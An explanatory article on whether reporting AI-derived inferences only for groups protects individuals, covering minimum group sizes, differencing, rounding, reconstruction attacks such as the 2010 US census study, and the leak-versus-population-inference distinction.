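# Does reporting AI inferences only about groups protect the people in them?

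## What group-level reporting is and the two ways it can harm people

Group-level reporting means collecting data about individual people and releasing figures or descriptions only for groups, not for named individuals. Census offices have long done this by collecting a form from every household and publishing counts for towns and districts. Companies, hospitals and public bodies now do much the same with AI models. They run a model over messages, survey answers or payment records to get a guess about each person, then show managers or the public a figure for each team, neighbourhood or type of customer.

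Many of these organisations present the absence of names as protection for the people concerned, and it does protect them from some things. But a report without names can still reveal a fact about somebody whose data went into it. Even if it reveals no such fact, it can lead a reader to treat every member of a group according to the group's figure. Anyone deciding whether to release or use such a report has to check for both harms, because measures that prevent the first do little about the second.

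### From one person's messages to a team's figure

Suppose a firm has 20 teams of ten people and one team of four. It runs an AI model over staff messages to flag each employee who seems likely to leave within six months. Managers see only the share of each team that was flagged. The firm sets a minimum group size of five and withholds results for any smaller group, so managers see no figure for the team of four. Statisticians call this suppression.

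A figure goes through several steps before it reaches a manager. The process starts with data, here the messages that employees wrote to one another. The model uses these to draw an inference about each employee, meaning a conclusion that nobody recorded directly. It may flag someone as likely to leave because of their tone or how often they write, even if no message contains the words "I am leaving". The firm then sorts employees into groups. It could use existing teams, group people by age or office, or let software put similar people together. Next, it counts the flags in each group, so three flags in a team of ten become 30%. If the data is text, a language model may instead write a short description of each group (a cluster summary), as Anthropic does for conversations with its chatbot Claude. The last step is release, when somebody decides who gets the figures and how often.

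Grouping and counting the results does not erase the inference about each person. Unless the firm deletes the file that lists a result for each of the 204 names, anyone with access can still open it after the managers get their percentages.

The firm is invented, but similar products are on the market. Workday, a software company, sells an employee survey tool called Peakon that predicts resignations. According to Workday's *Concept* page on the method, last updated in March 2024, a model trained on the leaving behaviour in millions of survey data points estimates each employee's risk of leaving from their engagement, loyalty and growth scores, survey participation and time at the company. The tool then averages those risks over each segment of the workforce and compares the segment with the company as a whole. It labels segments in the top 10% "severe". Because the label is based on rank,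 a company that hardly anyone wants to leave can still have a severe segment.

Peakon works from surveys and staff records, but some other tools work from messages. CNBC's 2024 report *How Walmart, Delta, Chevron and Starbucks are using AI* says that a company called Aware showed its clients how employees of a certain age group or in a particular place were responding to a new policy. Aware said that this analytics tool could not flag individual names, but that its separate eDiscovery tool could, for extreme threats and other behaviour that the client had defined in advance. Some employers skip the grouping altogether. The University of Reading's *Tool predicting NHS staff resignations scoops top AI prize* describes a tool at the Royal Berkshire NHS Foundation Trust, a hospital trust in England, that predicts how likely staff are to resign and shows HR teams what drives an individual's risk.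 Reporting on groups is a choice that an organisation makes about the last steps of the chain, and the model would run just as well without it.

How good are the firm's flags? In truth, 10% of its staff will leave within six months. The model flags 80% of the people who will leave and 10% of the people who will stay. For the 200 people in the teams of ten, that gives:

| | Will leave | Will stay | Total |
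|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 18 | 34 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 162 | 166 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The model flags 34 of the 200 people (17%), and 16 of those flags (about 47%) are right. Most of the flags are wrong, even though the error rates sound respectable, because stayers outnumber leavers nine to one. The model wrongly flags a tenth of the 180 stayers, or 18 people, and correctly flags four-fifths of the 20 leavers, or 16 people. The average team of ten has one member who will leave and 1.7 who are flagged.

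### Why organisations report on groups

The table shows one good reason to report only a percentage. If managers saw names, 18 people with no plan to leave would be identified to their own boss as likely quitters. A percentage at least avoids naming them.

A group figure can also be more accurate than the individual flags behind it. Someone who knows the model's error rates can work out from the firm-wide 17% that 10% of staff are actually leaving. They subtract the 10% that the model would flag if nobody were leaving, then divide by the 70-point gap between the flag rates for leavers and stayers. Many of the individual mistakes cancel out over 200 people, but they mostly don't in a team of ten, where a single flag changes the share by ten points.

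Much of what societies know about themselves comes from group-level figures. Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023), most of them at the US Census Bureau, point to their use in distributing political representation, business decisions, research and government planning in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*. Companies also use such figures for more modest purposes. Green (2026), in *Employee listening*, reported that software reading Slack and email can flag a drop in a team's tone but cannot identify whether workload, a manager or a reorganisation caused it. An analyst at the research firm Gartner advised employers to pair such tools with direct questions to staff. A manager who sees a drop can then ask the whole team about its workload without singling anybody out.

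Employers also need their employees' trust, because an employer that exposed people would soon have little left to analyse. Workday tells its customers that Attrition Prediction protects "individual employee identity" by showing only segments. On its *Concept* page about reporting the results, Workday also warns that employees may give no meaningful feedback, or none at all, if they do not understand how the system keeps their answers confidential.

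There is also a legal reason to report only on groups. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous data, so it does not cover a percentage that identifies nobody, though it still covers the work of producing that percentage from personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, explains this in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026).

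### Leaks and population inferences

The same guidance gives an example in which subtracting one group's total pay from another's reveals one person's salary. A company publishes the total pay of its engineers, €550,000 a year. An internal report shows that the company has six engineers, and that five of them make up the Product Engineering team, whose salaries total €480,000. Neither document gives any individual's pay, but a reader with both can work out that the sixth engineer earns €70,000.

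A bank studies anonymised records of its old loans and finds that people with a particular combination of attributes tend not to repay. A new applicant has that combination, so the bank rates them a high risk. The applicant was never in the records, so the records cannot have leaked anything about them. The bank has made a population inference, a conclusion about a person drawn from what is true of people like them, without using that person's own data. The applicant may still be refused the loan, and stricter anonymisation of the old records would not have helped.

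The engineer's case and the applicant's differ in whose data the conclusion depends on. The leave-one-out test for this is whether a reader could still have drawn the conclusion if the organisation had removed the person's data before making the report. Without the sixth engineer, both payroll totals would be €480,000 and a reader could not work out the €70,000 figure, so the two documents together leaked it. The loan applicant was never in the bank's records, so a reader could still draw the same conclusion about them.

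*Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (Kifer, Messing and colleagues, 2020) compares two worlds in which somebody carries out the same analysis and publishes the result, one with your data and one without it. If a reader would learn nearly the same about you in both, any harm that follows did not come from your being in the data. Differential privacy quantifies "nearly" by setting a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. The EDPB proposes a version without the mathematics, in which the report is produced with and without the person's records to see whether the inference works only when they are included.

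Researchers in this field hold that an inference about a population violates nobody's privacy. Their usual example is a large American study, run from the 1950s to the 1970s, that established the link between smoking and cancer. Jarmin and colleagues note that smokers' insurance rates may have gone up as a result, even for smokers who took no part in the study. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) adds that the study cannot have breached the privacy of people born after 1972, because it could not have used their data. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and seven colleagues wrote in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021) that to call such a conclusion a privacy violation "is to define science to be a privacy attack".

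If every conclusion about a person counted as a leak, no informative statistic could be released without one. European regulators came close to that position in a 2014 opinion. *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (2024) points out that the opinion's definition of inference did not separate what depends on a person's own data from what holds for a whole population. Taken to the extreme, the definition could even cover the conclusion that somebody over 50 is also over 40.

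Still, the smoking argument only settles what to call the harm and does not reduce it. Kifer and colleagues acknowledge that a person may strongly prefer that nobody had run the analysis. Their example is Facebook "Likes", which correlate with sexual orientation, political affiliation and religious views. A researcher can learn those correlations without exposing anyone in the study, and anyone can then apply them to a stranger whose Likes are public. Jarmin and colleagues agree that such inferences can do damage, and treat it as a matter for a separate decision. They write that if the Census Bureau learned that the main users of one of its products were foreign intelligence agencies trying to manipulate US elections, it would probably stop releasing that product, even if no confidential record had leaked. So people who insist on the distinction also accept that a report can pass every test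 for leaks and still be unfit to release.

### Applying the test to the firm

In a report on a team of ten, one number can combine a leak and a population inference. Suppose the report shows three flags, and a manager concludes that Ana, a team member, has about a 30% chance of having been flagged. Without Ana's messages, the report would show three flags among nine people (33%) if the model had not flagged her, and two among nine (22%) if it had. Either way, the manager could have made a roughly similar guess from her colleagues' messages alone, so most of the conclusion is a population inference and a smaller part comes from her own messages. The same is true for a smoker who did take part in the cancer study. Jarmin and colleagues expect any sound measure of disclosure to distinguish how much of an inference comes from each source.

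A person's own data make more difference to what others can learn about her when her team is unanimous. In another of the EDPB's examples, a line manager learns that every team member answered a survey and that nobody rated the company culture above 3 out of 5. The manager now knows that each of them is critical of the culture. If one person's answer had been missing, the manager might have suspected that this person was critical too, but could not have known.

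Colleagues write about each other, so if the firm removed only the messages Ana wrote, a teammate's remark about her job interview would stay in. The EDPB's version of the test removes all data relating to the person. That seems the only sensible reading for a firm that analyses messages, though it is much harder to do than deleting one row from a payroll.

Kifer and colleagues warn that even a careful test can miss secrets that many people's data share, because it checks the effect of only one person's data at a time. Their main case is the genome, which contains information about close relatives. In an office, all ten members of a team might be planning to leave together for a competitor, and all ten might have written about it. Removing any one person's messages would not change the conclusion that the team is about to leave, so the test would not count it as a leak, even though the team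 surely would.

The first checks are for leaks. They cover whether the groups are large and mixed enough, what several reports reveal together, how much protection added noise gives, and what slips into summaries written by language models. The next checks cover what a reader can conclude about each member from the report, whom those conclusions wrong, and how organisations have used such reports to target places and to rank and discipline workers. The last checks cover the rules that apply and the limits to set on use.

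## Choosing groups that are large and mixed enough

Organisations that report on groups usually rely on a minimum group size. This is a sensible start, because a figure for a group of one is that person's result. But a report can still expose people in groups well above the minimum, and readers can sometimes calculate a withheld figure from the published ones.

Checking a single report starts with a list of every group that will get a figure. For the firm, that means its teams, its departments and the company as a whole. If managers can filter the results by age or office, every combination they could choose is a group too. The list also needs the number of people whose data went into each figure. This number can be smaller than the headcount, since some employees skip a survey or send hardly any messages. It can also be much smaller than the number of records. The Government Analysis Function,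 which publishes guidance for analysts across the UK government, warns that a 4 in a table of hospital admissions could be one patient admitted four times.

The next step is to choose a minimum group size and merge or withhold any group below it. Groups that meet the minimum still need checking, because everyone in a group may have the same result, a member may know enough to identify colleagues, or a reader may be able to recover a withheld figure by subtraction.

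### Minimum sizes now in use

Makers of workplace software mostly set the minimum group size at around five. Microsoft's Viva Insights, which analyses employees' emails, meetings and chats, requires a minimum group size of at least five, and Microsoft's *Customize Viva Insights privacy settings* gives no reason for the number. Viva Glint, the company's survey tool, has a default minimum of five responses for scores, which customers can lower to three, and ten for written comments, according to Microsoft's *Manage Viva Glint confidentiality thresholds*. Microsoft's customer presentation *Viva Glint* (2024) warned that going below five could make results less reliable, but gave confidentiality as the reason for wanting ten responses before a supervisor reads comments.

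Other survey companies set similar minimum group sizes. Gallup's *Are there times when I won’t receive a report* gives a default of four respondents, and Qualtrics' *Confidentiality Overview (EX)* gives five for both scores and comments. Workday's *FAQ* (2025) gives three as the lowest setting for scores in Peakon.

Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes, have a rule that looks stricter. Researchers who use their records may not publish any count from 1 to 10, or any percentage from which a reader could calculate one. ResDAC's *CMS Cell Size Suppression Policy* (2024) says the rule is meant to stop anyone identifying patients, but does not explain why the cutoff is ten.

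The Medicare rule sets a minimum for the reported count, whereas the workplace rules set a minimum for the size of the group. A team of ten with three flags passes a minimum group size of five, but reporting the 3 would break Medicare's rule. Since the model flags 17% of the firm's staff, a group would need about 65 people to have 11 flags on average. Anyone comparing two organisations' minimums should first check what each one counts.

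Official statisticians have an argument for a minimum count of three. The Government Analysis Function advises treating counts of one or two as unsafe in tables for small areas. A count of one isolates a person, and in a count of two, each person may be able to identify the other. With three, no member can learn another's details just by ruling themselves out.

Ritchie (2022), in *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, found no comparable argument for any higher minimum, and concluded that "ten is popular because it is popular". In 2003 a research laboratory at the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's statistics agency, raised its minimum from three to ten. Simulations had suggested that the risk from subtraction became negligible once the minimum passed five, but nobody has them any more. By Ritchie's account, staff chose ten mainly because it was high enough to avoid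 questions about subtraction and researchers would accept it. Ten is still the default for results leaving the ONS's secure research service. The Department for Education's *Statistical Disclosure Control Policy for DfE data* (2026) justifies ten on the grounds that it protects confidentiality across a range of datasets and is easy to check.

For a report that goes to managers, a minimum group size of ten is a better starting point than five, because managers know their staff. A reply in *Minimum group size* (2021), a thread on Microsoft's user forum, gives that reason for a minimum of ten in one Viva feature. But there is no evidence that groups become safe at exactly ten, and no minimum size solves the problems below.

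### When everyone gets the same result

Suppose the model flags all ten members of a team. The report shows 100%, so the manager learns the result for every member, as with the unanimous survey team. Many of the flags may be wrong, but the report has still revealed the individual results it was supposed to hide.

Computer scientists met this problem in a standard called k-anonymity. Under Sweeney's (2002) definition, a release meets the standard if nobody can distinguish any person's information from that of at least k − 1 other people in it. Suppose the firm published one row per employee, showing only the team and the flag. A reader who knew Ana's team could not tell which of its ten rows was hers, so the release would meet the standard with k equal to ten. But if all ten rows were marked "flagged", the reader would still learn that Ana was flagged.

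To deal with such groups, Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues proposed in *ℓ-diversity* that each set of people whom a reader cannot tell apart must also contain at least ℓ "well-represented" values of the sensitive attribute. The loosest form requires only ℓ different values. A flag has only two values, yes and no, so a team with nine of its ten members flagged would pass, even though a manager who assumed that any given member was flagged would be right nine times out of ten. Stricter forms also limit how large a share the most common value can have, and a firm that reports a yes-or-no result needs such a limit.

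Teams with no flags are uniform too, and they are much more common. If flags fell at random, a team of ten would have none about 16% of the time, so about three of the firm's 20 teams would show 0%. A manager who sees that figure knows that the model flagged none of the team's members. Knowing this may do little harm here, though a manager with money for pay rises might decide that nobody on the team needs one.

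Whether a zero is harmless depends on what it counts. Medicare's rule allows zeros, and the Department for Education generally does too. But the Department doesn't allow them in figures on the school attainment of children in need of social services, because a zero could reveal that every child in a group had missed a particular grade.

### When a member can name the rest

Ben, a hypothetical employee, works in a team of six in which the model flagged five people. He has just signed up for a two-year training course at the firm and mentions it in half his messages, so he is confident that the model did not flag him. If he is right, he can infer that it flagged all five of his colleagues. He could be wrong, since the model flags one in ten people who stay, but then he would be mistaken about only one colleague.

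This team has only one unflagged person, which is a problem even though the team meets a minimum size of five and is not unanimous. Having only one flagged person is also a problem, because a count of one can encourage others to try to identify that person, as the Government Analysis Function points out.

A small count is easy to miss when the report shows only the large one. In an example from Ritchie, a table of 20 people shows that 90% are white, so any reader can work out that two are not. Ritchie simulated tables of 500 people with this weakness, using traits that 90% to 99% of them shared. Raising the minimum count from three to 30 increased the share of trials with no hidden count of one or two only from 1% to 5%.

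A better rule for the firm is to require at least three flagged and three unflagged people, so that a team of ten gets an exact figure only if it has between three and seven flags. This applies the statisticians' argument for three to both counts. Three is still a low minimum for a workplace. The Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026) treats three as safe on the assumption that people who answered a survey can identify at most one other person who did. In a team, everyone knows who the other members are, and three friends can share what they know.

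If flags fell at random, the rule would also leave the managers of about 15 of the 20 teams with no figure, because those teams would have fewer than three flags. Merging teams into groups of 30 would reduce the share of groups with fewer than three flags to about one in ten, but two-thirds of the people counted in each manager's figure would then work for someone else.

The firm could recover some of the lost information by showing "2 or fewer" instead of a blank. Most teams would then get a usable answer, and a reader could not tell a team with no flags from a team with two. High counts need a wider band, because a manager who sees "8 or more" still learns that the model flagged nearly everyone. "More than half" reveals less and is probably enough to prompt a conversation with the team.

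### When subtraction recovers a withheld figure

Now suppose that the firm applies only its minimum group size of five. One department has three teams of ten and the team of four, and its report looks like this:

| | People | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Team A | 10 | 2 |
| Team B | 10 | 1 |
| Team C | 10 | 2 |
| Team D | 4 | withheld |
| Whole department | 34 | 9 |

The three teams with published figures have five flags in total. The department has nine, so the other four belong to Team D, which has four members. The firm withheld Team D's figure to protect those four people, but readers can work out by subtraction that the model flagged all of them.

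Statisticians call this differencing, and the sixth engineer's salary leaked the same way. Publishing percentages instead of counts would not have prevented it. A reader who knows that the department has 34 people and a flag rate of 26% can work out that nine have flags, because eight would be 24% and ten would be 29%.

The usual remedy is to withhold a second group's figure, which statisticians call secondary suppression. If the firm also hides Team B's figure, a reader can work out only that Teams B and D together have five flags among 14 people. The firm has to hide Team B's figure from that team's manager too, even though the team is large enough to report on, because the manager could subtract Team B's one flag from the five and get Team D's four.

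Protecting small counts can mean hiding most of a detailed table. The Government Analysis Function gives an example with 12 counts of people claiming benefits, broken down by age and type of benefit. Protecting the small counts and zeros means hiding nine of the 12, after which, it says, "little useful information remains". It advises trying to merge categories first. For the firm, that would mean publishing Teams B and D as one group of 14.

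Survey software can withhold a second group automatically, but the default settings may not do so in a case like Team D's. Microsoft's *Understand Viva Glint confidentiality and suppression in reports* describes a default that keeps hiding the next smallest group until the hidden groups together contain at least two responses. If the tool hides a group with one response, it therefore hides a second group too. But a hidden team of four already has more than two responses, so the tool hides nothing else, and a reader could work out the team's average score from the department's average and the other teams' scores. A safer setting would require the hidden groups together to meet the full minimum size and be mixed enough.

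Microsoft also makes an exception for groups with at least 400 responses, which stay visible even next to a single hidden respondent. This is defensible because one person can move an average over 400 people by at most a quarter of a point on a scale of 0 to 100, so scores shown as whole numbers would hide that person's answer.

Some organisations hide the small group and then recalculate the total from the groups that remain. The firm would show five flags among 30 people for the department. This works until another report, such as a breakdown of the same department by age, gives the real total.

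Raising the minimum group size can let readers recover more withheld figures, because more figures are withheld. Ritchie tried different minimums on 686 records from charities' accounts, using two tables with adjusted totals. Comparing the totals recovered no withheld counts when the minimum was six or less, but recovered them in 80% of the rows when it was ten. Ritchie counted any recovered number below the minimum, even a nine, and none was a one or a two, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. But an organisation that had promised never to reveal a count below ten would still have broken its promise.

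Rounding protects against subtraction without leaving gaps in the table. Statistics New Zealand publishes census counts as multiples of three. If the firm rounded to the nearest three, Teams A and C would each show 3, Team B would show 0 and the department would show 9. The true department total could then be from eight to ten, and the true sum for the three teams from four to nine. Team D could have any number of flags from zero to four, so the reader learns nothing about it. The firm would also have to calculate its percentages from the rounded counts, because readers could use exact percentages to undo the rounding.

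For teams this small, rounding destroys most of the information. Nearly every team in the firm would show either 0 or 3, and a manager could not tell two flags from four. The method works better for departments and whole companies, where being off by one hardly matters.

A third approach is to keep the groups fixed. If one report covers staff aged 50 and over and another covers staff aged 51 and over, a reader can compare them to learn about the 50-year-olds, and there may be only one. The Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026) says that using the same breakdowns every time should prevent such problems. Scotland's census office likewise created only one set of its smallest areas. National Records of Scotland's *Disclosure Control* explains that a reader could have subtracted overlapping sets from each other to get results for areas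 below the minimum size.

Fixed groups are easy to run, but people cannot use them to answer new questions. A director who wants to know whether remote staff are more likely to leave cannot find out if the firm reports only by team. Fixed groups are hardest to combine with filters that managers control themselves. Viva Glint has a setting that stops users isolating hidden groups with filters, but an administrator has to turn it on.

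All these remedies become harder to check as the firm releases more tables, and a reader with enough totals may be able to reconstruct individual records. The firm should at least keep a log of what it has released and to whom, so that it can check each new table against earlier ones.

### When somebody joins or leaves

In March, the report shows three flags in Ana's team of ten. In April, Ana moves to another department, and the report shows two flags among the nine people who stayed. If none of their flags changed, the third flag was Ana's, and her new manager can work this out in Ana's first week. If the count had stayed at three, the manager could have worked out in the same way that the model had not flagged her.

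Both reports meet the minimum size, and the firm used the same teams both times, so keeping the groups fixed doesn't help. The people who join or leave a team between two reports form a small group, and here that group has one member.

Uncertainty about the other nine people protects Ana. The firm runs its model on new messages each month, so a colleague might have lost a flag in April while Ana never had one. This uncertainty grows as time passes and more people join or leave. The Government Analysis Function warns against releasing the same measures too often, especially daily, because little changes from one release to the next. If the firm reported quarterly instead of monthly, a change in one team's count would be harder to attribute to one person.

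Waiting means that managers get their figures late. With a quarterly report, some of the people who were about to leave will have gone before anyone sees the number. Waiting also doesn't help much in a team where Ana's move is the only change all quarter. For such teams, the firm could keep reporting the old figure until several people have joined or left, and then check those people as it would any other group.

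Rounding helps only sometimes. Rounded to the nearest three, March's 3 and April's 2 both appear as 3, which hides Ana's departure. But if the count had gone from two to one, the rounded figure would have dropped from 3 to 0, and a reader who knew that only Ana had moved could still draw the same conclusion. Bands such as "2 or fewer" have the same weakness when a count crosses from one band to the next.

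### Written comments

Many employee surveys include a box for comments, and no minimum group size can make a comment anonymous, because it stays in the writer's own words, while a score is averaged with other people's. A comment also fails the leave-one-out test, because removing the writer's data removes the comment.

Workday tells employees that managers see their comments exactly as they wrote them, without names. Microsoft's *How Viva Glint protects your privacy* includes a standard survey notice, which says that the employer will see comments word for word if at least ten people respond to a question, and adds, "Take care not to identify yourself in the comments." The minimum of ten counts everyone who answered the question, but far fewer may have written a comment. In one of Microsoft's examples, a manager has 13 respondents and can read four comments.

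Suppose one of the four writes, "Since I came back from parental leave, nobody has invited me to the planning meeting." If only one person on the team has been on leave, the manager knows who wrote it. A manager who has read someone's emails for years may also recognise their writing by a favourite phrase, a repeated spelling mistake or a lack of capitals.

A larger group does more to hide who wrote a general comment than who wrote a specific one. "Pay is too low" could have come from any of the 13 respondents. The comment about parental leave might still identify one person in a department of 400, if only one person there recently returned from leave and used to attend that meeting.

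The employer could show comments only to people who do not work with the writers, such as a central HR team. Somebody outside the team could also rewrite the comments before the manager sees them. Rewriting removes the writer's style, but it also has to remove the mention of parental leave, and then the manager may not understand what went wrong. The employer could instead report only themes and the number of people who raised each one, applying the same checks as for any other count. A language model can rewrite the comments or find the themes, but somebody still has to check that its text does not repeat identifying details.

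A warning like Microsoft's takes almost no effort, but it leaves employees to protect their own anonymity, and they may leave out the details that would have made their complaint useful. An employer that wants managers to read the original words should tell staff, before they start typing, that their manager may recognise them.

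## Testing what many reports reveal together

A reader could work out from just a few totals that the model had flagged everyone in Team D. With enough totals, a reader can sometimes work out the result for nearly every person in the data. Statisticians call this reconstruction. An organisation that checks one report at a time will miss this risk, because each total may be harmless by itself.

### Solving for individual results

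Give each of three employees, A, B and C, a 1 if the model flagged them and a 0 if it did not. A reader sees a total for each pair:

- A + B = 1
- B + C = 1
- A + C = 2

The three totals add up to 4, which counts each employee twice, so the three employees have two flags between them. Subtracting the total for A and B leaves 1 for C. Subtracting the other totals in the same way gives 1 for A and 0 for B. Although each total covers two people, only one set of individual results fits all three.

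A minimum group size of five would block these totals, but the method also works with larger groups. Suppose the model flagged five members of a team of ten, and the manager can use filters to leave out any one member. Each of the ten possible groups of nine contains four or five flags, so all of them are large and mixed enough to pass the firm's checks. The ten counts add up to 45, and each flag is counted in nine groups, so the team has five flags. When a group has only four, the manager knows that the person left out was flagged.

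Real breakdowns are rarely this neat. A manager is more likely to have counts by team, age band, office and length of service. The manager already knows who belongs to each group, so each count gives one equation about their individual results. Ordinary optimisation software can then search for a set of individual results that fits every equation.

Working out everyone's result generally takes about as many totals as there are people, and the groups must overlap. Counts for the firm's 20 teams of ten give only 20 equations for 200 people, which usually leaves many possible answers. Yes-or-no results can need far fewer equations, though, because a count of zero flags in a team of ten reveals all ten results.

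### How accurate the totals have to be

In 2003 the computer scientists Dinur and Nissim proved that the equations often still work when the totals contain small errors. Someone with enough counts that are accurate enough can recover nearly all of the individual results. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains two versions of the proof.

In the simpler version, each of *n* people has a secret 0 or 1. An attacker, meaning anyone who tries to learn individual results, gets a count of the 1s in every possible group of these people. Each count is off by at most α*n*. The attacker then picks any set of guesses that fits all the counts to within that error. Those guesses will be wrong about at most 4α*n* people. For example, if each count can be off by up to 5% of *n* (α = 0.05), the attacker gets at least 80% of the secrets right.

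To see why, suppose the guesses are wrong about more than 4α*n* people. Then the attacker either guessed 0 for more than 2α*n* people whose secret is 1, or guessed 1 for more than 2α*n* people whose secret is 0. Whichever set is that large is one of the groups for which the attacker has a count, and its guessed total differs from its true total by more than 2α*n*. But both totals must be within α*n* of the published count, so they can differ by at most 2α*n*. The attacker would therefore have used the published count to reject those guesses.

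An error of 5% of the firm's 200 people would put each count off by up to ten, and the attacker would still get at least 160 people right. But the model flagged only 34 people, so anyone could get 166 right without seeing the counts by guessing that nobody has a flag. If each count were off by at most two, the attacker would get at least 192 right, a real improvement on that guess.

Nobody could collect a count for every possible group, because 200 people can form more than 10^60 groups. The second version of the proof needs only a number of randomly chosen groups proportional to *n*, as long as the errors are small compared with the square root of *n*. With high probability, the number of wrong guesses is then at most a constant times (α*n*)². The square root of 200 is about 14, and rounding to the nearest multiple of three changes a count by at most one. So rounding that protects against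 a single subtraction may not protect against several hundred overlapping counts.

A firm that publishes only one count per team faces little risk from this because each person appears in one group. Dashboards and query tools are riskier because they let users create overlapping groups. Cohen and colleagues report that some of them had already recovered data from Diffix, a commercial system that answers questions about a dataset and tries to prevent reconstruction with less noise than theory requires. To their knowledge, nobody had done this before to a commercial product built to protect privacy.

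### The 2010 US census

The largest known test used the US Census Bureau's tables. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) describes how Bureau staff and contractors tried to rebuild the census records from figures anyone could download. The Bureau had published more than 150 billion figures, many of them for census blocks, the smallest areas it uses, and some blocks have only one resident.

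The Bureau had protected the data by swapping some households between areas before it made the tables. It did not consider the swapped records safe to publish. Any individual records it released had to come from a 10% sample and could not identify any area with fewer than 100,000 people. Yet it published tables for areas as small as a single block without further protection, assuming that adding people up made the results safe.

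One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident in the 2010 tables. One table shows that this person was white, another that he was a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he was not Hispanic. In a block in Jefferson County, Alabama, only one set of records for the 16 residents fits the tables. Twelve of the residents were Black, and the only man aged 67 to 69 was white. Anyone who knew that man's age and address could learn his race from the tables.

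The team used software to solve the same kind of puzzle for the whole country, using 34 of the 180 sets of tables. The software produced 308.7 million records, each giving a block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. About 92% of them agreed with a real census response when the team compared ages in bands, and 47% when it compared exact ages. Most block tables gave ages only in bands, so the software often had to choose an exact age within a band.

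An attacker also has to know which of the records to trust. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, notes that many different databases may fit the same published figures. The Bureau's team measured how much any two sets of records that fit a block's figures could differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, only one set fit, so an attacker could be certain of having the swapped records for the 97 million people who lived there. Domingo-Ferrer's point still holds for the other 212 million, although most of their records could vary only in race, ethnicity or exact age.

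These records have no names, so the team matched them by block, sex and age to two lists of named people. One list came from commercial data that anybody could have bought around 2010. The other came from the census itself and represented an attacker with excellent information. The team then checked whether the race and ethnicity it had attached to each name matched that person's real census response.

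| | Commercial list | Census list |
|---|---|---|
| Named people on the list | 286.7 million | 276.0 million |
| Matched to a reconstructed record | 166.1 million | 267.8 million |
| Confirmed as correct | 68.5 million | 208.5 million |
| Correct share of matches | 41.2% | 77.9% |
| Correct share when guessing the block's most common answer | 45.9% | 76.6% |

### How much a guess would have got right

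The last row of the table is central to a long dispute. Guessing the most common race and ethnicity in each person's block, without using the reconstruction, would have done better than the attack with the commercial list. The attack did better than this guess by about one percentage point when it used the census list.

The Bureau's critics had made this argument about its earlier results. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) objected in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* that the Bureau had counted its matches without asking how many would occur by chance. In the version they examined, 46.5% of reconstructed records matched someone in the same block on age, sex, race and ethnicity.

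Ruggles and Van Riper filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people of random age and sex, then drew new random pairs of age and sex and looked for matches in the blocks. They found one 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block would be right for 77.8% of people. Multiplying the two rates gives a match rate of 40.9% from chance alone, less than six points below the Bureau's.

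Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, went further and made the guess from a version of the 2010 tables to which the Bureau had added noise. Using only a person's address, he looked up the most common race and ethnicity in their block. His guesses were about 75% accurate for 98% of people. The Bureau's attack had reached the same accuracy for 85% of people, and it also needed their age and sex. For 11% of people, the guess was almost certain to be right because everybody in their block had the same race and ethnicity.

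Francis did not conclude that the noisy tables were unsafe. He argued that because the Bureau publishes block figures to show people what neighbourhoods are like, it could not count that knowledge as a breach. He also gave an example of reconstruction that harms nobody. Anyone who knows the number of men and women can rebuild a table that lists only the sex of thousands of people, but they learn nothing about any particular person.

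In reply, Abowd and colleagues accept that guessing does about as well on average, but argue that the average hides the people at risk. They imagine a block with nine white residents and one Asian resident. Guessing "white" for everyone is right for 90% of the block but wrong for the Asian resident. If the tables reveal that person's race, it is only because they include that person's response.

So the team looked at the about 3.4 million people who lived in a block with only one solution, were the only ones of their sex and age band there, and differed in race and ethnicity from the block's most common answer. With the census list, the attack found a match for 2.4 million of them and was right about 95% of those. Guessing the most common answer was right for 2.5%, and guessing in proportion to the block's make-up was right for 20%.

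In its reply, the Bureau's team also disputes how Ruggles and Van Riper counted matches. Their simulation let one resident match any number of random draws. The Bureau's team removed each record once it was matched, and says that failing to do this inflates the match rate. Ruggles and Van Riper's own figures are also consistent with a privacy problem in small places. In blocks with fewer than ten people, random draws got age and sex right only 2.6% of the time, while the Bureau's attack got all four characteristics right just over 20% of the time.

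Francis had asked the Bureau for cases in which re-identification revealed much more than the statistics were meant to. The 95% result answers that request well, but the team used confidential responses to pick out the people who differed from their neighbours. An outsider would have to start from reconstructed records that looked unusual. Some of those would look unusual only because of swapping, so the outsider's success rate could differ.

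The critics are right that for most of the population, the attack added little to a guess from the neighbourhood. But it added more for a much smaller number who stand out from their neighbours, as the Bureau argues, and an organisation cannot dismiss them because the average risk is low. The two sides also disagree about how much the disclosure matters. Ruggles and Van Riper note that race, age and sex are often easy to find elsewhere. Abowd and colleagues answer that the census also covers facts people may want to hide, such as an adopted child or more people in a flat than the lease allows, though they did not try to reconstruct those facts.

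### Working out whose data a report contains

Preventing reconstruction is not enough to keep people safe. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an organisation that throws away a random half of its records and calculates every figure from the rest. No attacker could recover three-quarters of the secrets, but the figures might still reveal everything about the people in the remaining half. An attacker may also just want to know whether somebody is in the data. Working that out from a published result is called membership inference.

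The best-known case comes from genetics. Researchers studying a disease compare people who have it with people who do not, and they used to publish how common each genetic variant was in the two groups. One participant in a study of 1,000 people can change such a frequency by no more than a tenth of a percentage point, so a single frequency seems to reveal little about any one person.

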